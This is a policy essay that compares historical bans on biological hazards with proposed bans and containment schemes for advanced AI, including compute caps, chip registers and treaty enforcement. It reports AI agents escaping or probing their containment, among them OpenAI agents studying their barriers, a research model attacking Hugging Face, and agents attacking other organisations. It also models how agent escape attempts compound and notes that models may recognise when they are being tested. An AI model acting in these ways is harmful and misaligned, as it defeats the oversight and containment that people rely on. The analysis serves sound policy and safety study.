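Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by RAND in November, confirms that nobody has created mirror life and that doing so might become possible in 10 to 30 years. No group is known to be working on it. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, also from RAND, warn that some laboratories have said they aim to create it and that a government might wrongly believe it could control mirror bacteria as a weapon. They advise the United States to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects others of trying, and to share information with China. The KGB briefings help explain this advice, since secret defensive research would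 give every rival an excuse to start its own.

The U.S. funding ban of July 2026 covers mirror organisms, but it mentions them only in footnotes, which do not specify how close a funded project may come to making a living cell.

The main dispute is how far short of a mirror cell to set the limit. Mirror molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, would make them cheaper to produce, but it would also remove one of the biggest obstacles to a mirror cell. Some scientists would allow a mirror ribosome as long as nobody puts it into a cell. Sebastian Oehm, who develops mirror proteins commercially and signed a later warning, wants the limit set well before that final step, because even a small breach there could be irreversible.

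Governments might be able to enforce a ban through DNA suppliers, by letting them sell short pieces of mirror DNA but nothing close to a whole genome. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, also reports a possible way of detecting mirror organisms. Detection would help confirm a breach, but by then it might be too late to reverse it.

### What separates the bans that held

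| Ban | Demand | Visibility | Capable actors | Inspection | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Strong in a few governments | Low, since vaccine plants look similar | Many states | None under the treaty | Nuclear and conventional weapons |
| Smallpox virus | Weak, apart from weapons programmes | Low for a vial, high for an outbreak | Few, but rising as DNA gets cheaper | Two repositories only | Related viruses |
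| Heritable editing | Moderate, with new investors | Low until someone announces a birth | Many fertility laboratories | Little | Embryo screening |
| Mirror life | Very weak | Fairly high, as many steps remain | None yet | None | Mirror molecules made chemically |

Four cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, but demand for the technology seems to matter most. Smallpox research and mirror life have stayed rare with almost no inspection outside the two repositories, because hardly anyone wants to do the work. The Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear weapons as a substitute, but it still built a biological arsenal because influential people wanted one.

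When demand for a technology is strong, a ban on developing it holds only if outsiders can detect the work. This is difficult in vaccine factories and fertility clinics, where inspectors can see few signs of banned work. Bans also hold better when few actors can do the work, because each can be watched or persuaded individually. This advantage tends to disappear as techniques spread. For example, the smallpox ban was easier to enforce when the only way to get the virus was from an existing laboratory stock.

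Of the four bans, the one on mirror life has the best conditions for holding but the weakest evidence that it will, since nobody can break it yet. It won't be properly tested until a laboratory can create mirror life and a government or investor sees a reason to do so.

### Breaches and restraint that nobody sees

In 1988 the Biological Weapons Convention would have looked fairly successful. The anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk had raised suspicions, but no defector had yet described Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program. A historian writing then would have missed the largest violation of any biological arms treaty, and we may be making similar mistakes about the present. Manheim and Lewis consider it nearly certain that some events involving biological weapons will never become known.

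The known violations are also an unusual sample. The Soviet programme became fully known as the Soviet state collapsed, Iraq's after it lost a war, and South Africa's, a smaller programme of the 1980s, after apartheid ended. Governments that cheated and stayed in power are probably missing from the list. These three cases imply a total of about six secret programmes if half are eventually exposed, or 15 if only one in five is.

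The evidence is also biased in the other direction, and bans may prevent far more than anyone can show. A general who never proposes a biological weapon because it is illegal leaves no document for historians to find, and neither does a doctor who turns down a couple asking for an edited child. Mirror life is a rare exception, because scientists who had wanted to create it said publicly that they had changed their minds after studying the danger, before any law prohibited the work.

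## What a ban on advanced AI would require

Companies and governments want advanced AI far more than almost anyone wants smallpox virus or mirror bacteria, so a ban on it could not rely on weak demand. The ban would need a clear definition of the forbidden work, a way to detect it, someone with the power to stop it, and a rule for when it may resume.

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, as quoted in the Senate bill summary *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), calls for a prohibition and sets conditions for lifting it, but does not cover detection or enforcement. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, goes further but would bind only the United States. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent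 American politician to seek an outright ban. The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

| | 2025 statement | Sanders–Casar bill | MIRI draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Developing superintelligence | Superintelligence, and for now any advanced AI development | Superintelligence, large training runs and research that leads towards it |
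| Detection | Not specified | Monitoring by a new federal department | Chip register, inspectors, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers |
| Enforcement | Not specified | Prison, forced closure of companies | Sanctions, then direct disruption |
| End | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | The pause ends when the department has staff and rules, the ban never | Proven safety methods, possibly after decades |

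### Defining superintelligence

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines a superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that merely "match" people across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording might have outlawed some of the leading models of 2026. The new wording is narrower, but someone still has to decide which tasks count and how many make up "most".

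Casar has also said that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign to watch for. If any one of these abilities makes a system illegal, the ban covers products already in use, because Anthropic has judged that one of its released models could help people with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon.

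The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test for that, or reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Scher and colleagues therefore set limits on things that inspectors can measure. Anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is presumed to be building superintelligence, so an inspector has to prove only the size of a training run, not its purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such presumption, which is one reason violations are so hard to prove.

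### A cap on computation

A cap on computation limits the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, which developers can estimate from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run.

The MIRI draft forbids training runs above 10^24 operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval in advance, and smaller runs need no approval. The cap is a third of the 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of its time. By mid-2025 companies had trained 50 to 100 models above the cap. People could keep using those models, but could add no more than 10^23 operations of further training.

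American bills set higher thresholds for training compute. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, defines advanced AI as systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to CongressDocket, and would let the energy secretary propose another definition for Congress to approve.

That higher line would already miss most Claude models released in 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that these models, some of which advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates of their training computation have typically been too high. Outsiders relying on those estimates would have thought that S. 2938 covered models that fell below its line, so whoever enforces a cap needs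 the companies' own records.

A fixed cap also weakens every year, because better methods produce more capable models with the same computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates this gain at about sixfold a year. Suppose a government sets the cap at 10^24 operations today and the gain continues. After one year, the largest legal run achieves what would take 6 × 10^24 operations with today's methods. After two years the figure is 3.6 × 10^25. After three it is about 2 × 10^26, more than most of the Claude models of 2026 needed, so developers could match today's leading models without breaking the rule.

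The MIRI draft assumes a slower gain of threefold a year. At that rate, the cap loses a factor of 100 in a little over four years, rather than about two and a half years at the sixfold rate. The Sanders–Casar line is ten times higher than MIRI's. It would be only a factor of ten below 10^26, and sixfold gains would close that gap in about 15 months.

As methods improved, the authorities would have to keep lowering the cap. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body can lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China approve it. If either refused, the cap would return to its previous level while the methods kept improving.

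### Finding the chips

Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Under the MIRI draft, anyone with a cluster of connected chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a declared facility open to inspectors. Countries would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. They would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would still count until inspectors had certified their destruction.

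Governments would look for undeclared clusters through sales records, power use, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Smaller clusters would escape monitoring, which is acceptable only as long as nobody can do much with them. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take two years to carry out 10^24 operations, but that protection disappears quickly if methods improve sixfold a year:

| Years from now | Operations needed to match a 10^24 model of today | Time on 16 H100s |
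|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 3 weeks |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 3 to 4 days |

After three years the run would fall into the band that needs no approval. Real chips rarely run at full speed, so the actual times are perhaps two or three times longer. The gains may also be smaller for small runs, because some improvements help mainly at large scale. Neither correction changes the conclusion much.

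Inside a declared facility, inspectors would have to distinguish training from running existing models, which would remain legal. For now this takes people on site, because chips that can securely report their own use are still in development. A training run in the middle band would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the facility. They would see the code and data and check that the developer used only techniques on an approved list. An unfamiliar technique would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research elsewhere.

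Sanders also introduced a cruder bill in March 2026. According to Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, it would stop the construction and upgrading of large AI data centres until Congress passes safety, labour and environmental laws. It covers sites that develop or run AI models at scale, and any site with high-performance or liquid-cooled equipment that draws more than 20 megawatts. The moratorium would be simple to enforce because building sites are easy to see, but companies could keep training better models in their existing data centres.

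### Limits on research

The MIRI draft also bans research that would make general AI models more capable or help people evade the treaty, because better methods weaken every limit on chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They want the ban to be narrow, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

By one estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence services to detect violations. Policing research is the weakest part of the plan, because a researcher can work out a better training method on a laptop, and a leaked method can make every hidden chip more useful. Carlsmith thinks this problem could greatly limit how long a restraint agreement lasts, especially between countries that suspect each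 other of racing in secret.

Counting researchers also becomes less useful as AI agents do more of the research. Scher and colleagues warned that once a model can automate much of AI development, governments will have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Their draft does not include controls on running models, and they expected it to work only if governments adopted it soon. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer of that year, so the draft may already need those controls.

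### Who enforces it and how it ends

The Sanders–Casar bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Developers would have to send it their plans before building an advanced system, and would need a charter to operate and approval to release anything. Violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Companies could also face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk says would force them to dissolve and give up their charters. These penalties would deter a large company far more than the $1 million fines in state AI laws.

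No government department stands above countries, so the MIRI draft gives control to a council that starts with only the United States and China, each with a veto. If a country breaks the rules, the others begin with diplomacy and sanctions and may go on to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its project. Gathering the chips in a few known places makes them easier to disable. Disabling them is the most dangerous part of the treaty, because a government that believes its data centre is legal could treat it as an act of war. The draft includes a process for settling disputes first.

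Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily join an international ban as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty but already accepts international nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States.

The texts differ most in how their restrictions would end. The 2025 statement assigns no one to decide when scientists have reached a consensus or the public supports going ahead. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the pause on advanced AI ends when the new department is fully staffed and has clear rules. That could happen before anyone knows how to control the systems, or never, if Congress created the department and then refused to fund it. The 2025 suspension of gain-of-function research similarly outlasted the government's own deadline.

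MIRI's suggested conditions for lifting the ban concern the hazard itself. They include a field of safety research with years of success, agreement among experts that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse and theft. In the terms used for recombinant DNA, the treaty is a moratorium, but people working in AI today might experience it as a prohibition because meeting the conditions could take decades.

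### Acting before another warning

Andrea Miotti of ControlAI wants governments to act without "waiting for another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). Miotti wrote this after a summer in which AI agents had attacked other organisations.

Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can tell beforehand which training run will produce a dangerous model, so a stop that waits for proof may come after such a model already exists. The authorities would then have to find and control every copy of it. Meanwhile, more chips spread around the world, and governments that understand what AI could do for them have more reason to build secret facilities.

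The events at OpenAI also support Miotti's point, because they show that people may not act on a timely warning. A monitoring tool raised an alarm two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but staff let the work continue.

The case for waiting is that evidence also builds support for a ban and helps its drafters draw the line in the right place. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies back it. A badly designed early ban could also discredit the idea. Carlsmith worries about such a political backlash, but he criticises people who accept that survival might require restraint and still oppose preparing for it, summarising their position as "our plan is to die".

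### Rival states and hidden projects

The most common objection to a ban is that China would keep developing advanced AI. Scher and colleagues partly agree. They estimated in 2025 that an American pause could last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between the two countries alone would hold for perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. They therefore want the two countries to use benefits and sanctions to get nearly every other country to join the ban.

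The Sanders–Casar bill would start the American pause immediately and tell the government to seek international agreements. Casar acknowledges that some people in the industry object to pausing before other countries agree to do the same. Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. That example supports inspection more than it supports pausing first, because the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles let each side inspect the other's bases.

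A country could also sign the treaty and cheat. With 10,000 H100s at full speed, a secret project could carry out 10^26 operations in about four months. At 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling, the site would draw about 14 megawatts. Many factories use as much, so power records alone would not expose the project. But the chips would cost over $300 million at the 2025 price, and sales on that scale are hard to hide when so few companies make such chips.

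Detection therefore looks more promising than it was for Soviet biological weapons, at least for the first few years. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk of a hidden project and the risk of dropping the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. A secret stockpile of chips from before the treaty would be the most serious problem, so the draft requires finding existing chips as well as tracking new ones.

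### Concentrated power and lost benefits

A treaty that tracks chips, watches researchers and gives two governments a veto could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept this and suggest narrow powers and public reporting as safeguards. They argue that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is close. If it is far off or impossible, the world will have built a monitoring system that is hard to dismantle, for little gain.

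The benefits lost to a ban could be very large. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Defenders of a ban answer that existing models would stay in use and that developers could still build narrow systems for medicine. This would preserve some of the benefits, but nobody knows what share.

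The argument for a long ban depends at least as much on what safety research can achieve during it as on how dangerous AI is. Suppose, as an invented example, that advanced AI would prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, but carries a 10% risk of killing all eight billion people alive. Each year of waiting would then mean 30 million deaths that AI would have prevented, while the risk amounts to 800 million expected deaths. If waiting removed the whole risk, it would be worthwhile for up to about 27 years, counting only people now alive. If it removed only a fifth of the risk, the limit would be about five years.

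### Slowing down by law

Several proposals would slow AI development without ruling out a ban. Carlsmith writes that a system of restraint might halt further progress, which he calls red-lighting, and might also approve the next step once developers have shown that it is safe, which he calls green-lighting. A halt is simpler than approval, which is harder still between countries because the evaluators would probably need to see algorithms that each side wants to keep secret.

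The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers four ways to do this within the United States. They were developed in about a week, and the paper calls them tentative.

- A pause: companies would have to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers, which leaves none for training.
- Compute shares: companies would use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable.
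- A time lag: companies could use a model in AI research only if its training ended at least nine months earlier.
- A risk limit: independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government would cap it.

A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. The proposed solution is to make companies publish the results and most of the code from the 25% set aside for safety research, so that any company that used it to get ahead would also help its competitors. The proposal still assumes that the safety research would speed up progress as much as another 5% of computing power would.

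The writers prefer the risk limit in principle, because it rewards a company for choosing a safer method as well as for going slowly. But it also relies most on the assessors' judgement, and a hostile government could use it against a company it disliked. Their example limits each company to a 1% risk of catastrophe a month. Three companies at that limit would together have about a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year and a half. The writers chose such a high figure because they think it may be the best the United States can do while staying ahead of China. They would much prefer an international agreement.

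One answer to the China objection, which also applies to measures milder than a ban, is that slower American progress would give Chinese companies less to copy. These companies train their models on the answers of American models, and may steal methods or weights. Slower American progress would therefore delay a country that follows the United States, but would not stop one that can lead by itself.

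Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days works like the time lag but is three to four and a half times shorter. It is one of five principles he wants in law. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the others as risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and pacing the frontier in general. The wait depends on the evaluators, because only someone inside a company can see which model its researchers are using.

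This goes well beyond Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for government power to block the release of dangerous models, backed by fines that rise with a company's worldwide revenue. Power over releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release the research model that carried out most of it.

### One facility for the whole world

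*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a different design, which combines containment in one place with prohibition everywhere else. A single, highly secure international laboratory would develop advanced AI. Its member states would forbid anyone else to do so and would share the benefits. Companies could still make narrow AI systems.

The nearest precedent for confining advanced AI research to a single facility is the World Health Organization's rules on smallpox, which allow only two sites to hold the virus. One facility is easier to inspect than many, and replacing ten laboratories with one of the same quality cuts the yearly chance of an escape to about a tenth. It would also end the race between companies, so staff could stop when a test went badly without falling behind a competitor.

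But a single facility would hold everything a thief wanted, and whoever controlled it might gain power over everyone else. Carlsmith especially worries about this in designs that allow progress to continue. The facility's scientists would also go home knowing how to build the forbidden systems. Official approval does not guarantee a trustworthy host, since one of the two smallpox repositories once belonged to the Soviet weapons programme.

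Scher and colleagues object mainly to the timing. They argue that nobody, including an international body, yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe. They would let a jointly monitored project begin only near the end of the ban, as one of the conditions for lifting it. When the facility should open therefore depends on whether researchers can solve the safety problems without building more capable models to study.

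### How far the United States and China have got

All the international designs need an agreement between Washington and Beijing. After a September 2026 summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). That week President Trump had told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that whoever wins the superintelligence race "wins". He also said he would use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so any treaty with his government would have to define the term carefully.

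Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to the Chinese account, AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement from the talks included this.

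By early December neither government had announced a limit on training, a shared register of chips or a right to inspect the other's data centres. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, had asked in September for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". The incident channel could be a first step towards such an agreement. MIRI's staged plan for reaching its treaty also begins with measures to build confidence and share information, long before anyone has to give up chips.

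## Where pathogens and AI differ

Many proposals for governing AI copy rules written for pathogens or nuclear weapons. A copied rule can fail if it depends on something that isn't true of AI. Six differences between pathogens and AI matter for the choice between containment and prohibition, with some favoring containment and others prohibition.

### Barriers against something that searches

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents could study the barriers that contained them and pass on what they learned, whereas a virus can mutate but can't do either.

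The yearly escape rates for laboratories count accidents, which are limited in number, whereas an AI agent can try many ways to escape in an hour. Suppose each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success. If 1,200 agents, about as many as used the message board at OpenAI, make ten attempts each, the chance that at least one escapes is about 70%. The chance might be higher if the agents share what they learn, and it would be lower if they all try the same thing.

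Extra barriers also help less, because they no longer fail independently. An agent that gets past one barrier can keep working on the next, perhaps with passwords it found on the way.

Developers can change the thing they are containing, which virologists do only occasionally. Training a model to respect its limits resembles breeding the disabled bacteria of the 1970s, which were meant to die outside the lab. But biologists could test how well those bacteria survived, whereas a test of a model's good behaviour is hard to trust if the model may recognise that it is being tested.

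This difference is an argument against containment that gets stronger as models become more capable. It favours prohibition for a superintelligence, but for models that developers can still monitor and switch off, it mainly means that the barriers have to be much better than those of 2026.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A pathogen has to spread from host to host, and most laboratory escapes end with the first infected person. A thief can copy model weights at almost no cost, and every copy works as well as the original. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. They add that anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the model's safeguards through further training.

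Much as a pathogen needs a host, a stolen model needs suitable chips to run on, and the largest models need many of them. This limits who can use a stolen frontier model, at least for a while.

Some of the danger from pathogens also comes from digital information. Anyone can read the smallpox genome, but turning it into a live virus takes laboratory skill. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, find that frontier AI systems have beaten experts on computer-based biology tasks, while controlled laboratory studies show that the need for hands-on skill is still a substantial obstacle. Someone who copies a working AI model faces no comparable obstacle.

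Since a single leak can be permanent, this difference favours prohibiting models that would be too dangerous if their weights leaked. The ban would have to come before training, because it could not retrieve weights that were already public. Guarding the weights also only delays others from getting similar capabilities, since they can train a similar model themselves. Lawfare cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which roughly matched an OpenAI model within a few months of that model's announcement.

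### Work that earns money

Laboratories try to contain dangerous pathogens, and few people would pay for access to them, whereas AI companies train models for customers to use. Containment that applied only inside the laboratory would miss the main use of AI, so in 2023 Anthropic set rules for using a model as well as for storing it. The biosafety levels contain little that resembles the rules for use, which are closer to the rules for selling medicines.

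A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch how customers use it, block requests and close accounts. A laboratory has no such control over a virus it has already shipped. The company loses this control if it publishes the model's weights.

Commercial interests also weaken self-restraint. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) describes a meeting 25 years after the original Asilomar conference, attended by many of its organisers. Participants agreed that the Asilomar model no longer suited new technologies, partly because commercial interests in genetics had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. AI developers had commercial interests long before anyone wrote a safety framework.

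AI engineers also lack a personal incentive that biologists have to follow safety rules. David Manheim, who helped compile the list of 71 pathogen exposures, notes that researchers generally accept biosafety rules because the rules protect them personally (Manheim (2024), *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*). An AI engineer who skips a safeguard is in no more danger than anyone else.

Commerce makes a ban more expensive and gives it powerful opponents, so this difference between pathogens and AI counts against prohibition. It also counts against voluntary containment and favours legally enforced containment that covers customers as well as laboratories.

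### Chips are easier to find than freezers

Dangerous pathogen work can be done in one room, whereas frontier training needs large data centres full of specialised chips. American auditors could not establish how many high-containment laboratories their country had. Klyman and Piliero compare the chips to uranium enrichment equipment, because both are scarce physical inputs that the final product cannot be made without. They estimated in 2024 that more than two thirds of AI computing power was in the United States and China.

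Large data centres are hard to hide, so a ban on advanced AI could hold better than the ban on biological weapons. Their visibility also helps containment, since inspectors could list every site that needs strong barriers.

Nuclear inspectors also have warning signs to look for, because a power station can operate without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. Klyman and Piliero find no comparable sign in AI, because a system that helps chemists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. An inspector can measure the size of a training run but can't tell from it what people will do with the model.

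### Hazards that grow and then become cheap

The smallpox virus in the two official repositories is the same one that laboratories held in the 1970s. The profiles of known pathogens in the CDC's manual can therefore remain useful for years. AI companies release more capable models every year, and a safe record with one model is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

Biology is not entirely stable either. Lingenfelter (2026) writes in *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook* that "biology changes faster than categories do", because a familiar organism can acquire an unfamiliar property. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* warns that AI may bring hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories into dangerous work outside the usual safety rules. They could cause an accident even if they mean no harm.

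The cost of training an AI to a given level of ability also falls quickly. If better methods keep cutting the computation needed by a factor of six each year, and nothing else changes, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost less than $1 million in about four years. Klyman and Piliero noted in 2024 that many models one generation behind the best were already free to download.

This difference favours neither strategy. Safeguards at the leading companies cannot contain an ability once many others have it, and a fixed legal limit lets more capable models through each year. Both strategies can delay the spread of a dangerous ability, which is valuable if people use the time to prepare.

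### What could play the part of immunity

Existing immunity may slow an outbreak, and governments can slow it further with vaccines and quarantine. Whether there are similar defenses against AI depends on the kind of harm.

Fixing vulnerable software before attackers reach it is the closest thing to vaccination against cyberattacks. The defences against biological weapons made with AI's help are mostly the ordinary ones, plus checks by companies that sell DNA. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* argues that much better checks on DNA orders would reduce the danger of publishing the weights of models that can help make such weapons, and that very advanced biodefence could eventually remove it. For now, it expects such releases to cause many deaths because these defences are not in place.

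The Belfer Center calls DNA screening a major gap because existing American rules do not bind all providers. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems have already outperformed experts on tests of evading such screening, so this defence will need constant improvement. Even the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says safeguards on models need complementary measures across society.

Quarantining an escaped AI agent would mean shutting down the computers it runs on, which works only while the developer controls them. Members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in the week that OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack became public, according to *Five Things* (2026).

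Manheim is pessimistic about defence in general. Pathogens attack bodies, which evolved to resist them, whereas AI could also attack computers, infrastructure, markets and political institutions, few of which were designed to withstand it. Readers of his essay objected that pathogens also attack crops and ecosystems, and that immunologists would not describe immunology as well understood. Both objections are fair and make pathogens a greater concern, but they don't reduce the concern about AI.

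Society can survive an occasional failure of containment if outside defences work, but it may not survive even one if there are none. This is why scientists want to prohibit mirror bacteria instead of storing them at BSL-4. Today's AI models are more like ordinary pathogens in this respect, and a superintelligence would be more like mirror bacteria.

### RAND's four comparisons

Pathogens are only one possible model for AI. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, compares generative AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four because influential people had already proposed copying parts of their governance, and because they differ from one another.

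For each technology he tells the history of its governance and lists its similarities to AI and differences from it. He asks whether people agreed on norms, whether there was something physical to control, and how well governments worked with the private sector. He also compares the four on these characteristics:

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
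| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer concludes that AI is like all four and like none of them, and that the right model depends on how AI develops:

- If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can track, nuclear governance is the most useful model. An international agency could oversee development and share the benefits, so that countries had less reason to build their own systems.
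- If AI poses little risk, the internet is a better guide, with private organisations setting standards by consensus.
- If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, Vermeer prefers the approach taken to genetic engineering, in which trusted scientific bodies helped researchers agree on norms.

Vermeer treats encryption as a warning. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export until shortly after 1996. Determined users abroad got it anyway, and there is some evidence that American software companies lost business. The weakened versions made for export also left security flaws that people were still discovering in 2023. He therefore tells policymakers to be wary of any scheme that depends heavily on controlling software or model weights.

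The comparison with encryption seriously challenges AI safety frameworks, which put great emphasis on guarding model weights, but it is imperfect. Anyone who understood an encryption method could write a program to use it, whereas someone who understands how a frontier model works still needs either its weights or a great deal of computing power. The warning applies most strongly once the weights are public or similar models are cheap.

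As costs fall, an AI ability can also move from one of Vermeer's categories to another. When only a few companies can afford it, inspectors can treat it like nuclear technology. A few years later it may be both dangerous and cheap, and governments will need the norms and outside defences that suit his third case, even if they have banned frontier development or set up an agency to inspect it.

Vermeer thought a moratorium on AI would probably fail unless people agreed on the risks. He cited a 2023 call to pause AI development, which even many of its signatories ignored, but added that an incident might change the outcome. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 fit this prediction, although they were short and involved only one company.

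His comparison deliberately leaves out biological weapons and synthetic biology, so "genetic engineering" means recombinant DNA and the editing of human embryos. This omission matters here because pathogens that could cause a pandemic are a harder case, and their governance has moved towards prohibition.

Nuclear models still appear to dominate research on AI governance, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Klyman and Piliero think the differences between AI and nuclear weapons outweigh the similarities. They would rather limit what states do with AI than try to stop its spread. For example, states could agree to give notice of AI incidents or large training runs, as the American and Soviet navies agreed to do for dangerous manoeuvres. They would also borrow from biology by requiring strict risk assessments before release, like those for gain-of-function research.

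### The dispute over the biosafety analogy

Manheim strongly opposes the general claim that governments should regulate AI as they regulate pathogens. In 2024 he argued that AI had no agreed standards for safe work and no body to receive accident reports. American states have since begun to require such reports, so that part of his case is weaker. He accepts narrower comparisons, such as that countries may pursue both AI and biological weapons for their power without appreciating the danger of losing control.

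One reader replied that whether an analogy is helpful depends on the point it is meant to support. Manheim largely agreed but said that people often use this one carelessly. They therefore disagree mostly about how people use the analogy, and both positions are compatible with comparing pathogens and AI as long as the exact similarity is stated.

*Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI* borrows the CDC manual's structure, including its four levels, its profiles of known agents and a six-step risk assessment that laboratories keep repeating. Anthropic borrowed the levels more loosely. It once organised its whole policy around them, but in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) the notes on them are in an appendix.

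A system of levels does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and West (2025) make this criticism of AI safety in general in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that AI companies have adopted engineering terms such as "safety case" without the risk limits that gave them meaning, and have set their own limits when democratic institutions should set them. By contrast, the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

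The AI Futures Project gives a 1% chance of catastrophe a month for each company as an example of a risk limit. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the expected deaths from one company would be over 1,000 times Starr's limit. Copying the biosafety levels more closely would not determine the right limit, because they do not state an acceptable number of deaths either.

Others use the comparison to question the alarm about AI or the way the industry is run. In *Regulate or die!*, Honigsbaum (2026) says the warnings about superintelligence echo the fears about gain-of-function research, and asks whether the warnings are overblown. Angela Rasmussen, a virologist, is irritated by the suggestion that her field cannot regulate itself when AI laboratories have had containment breaches of their own. In a satirical piece, *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, Rasmussen (2026)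 says that virologists "are not allowed to take catastrophic risks".

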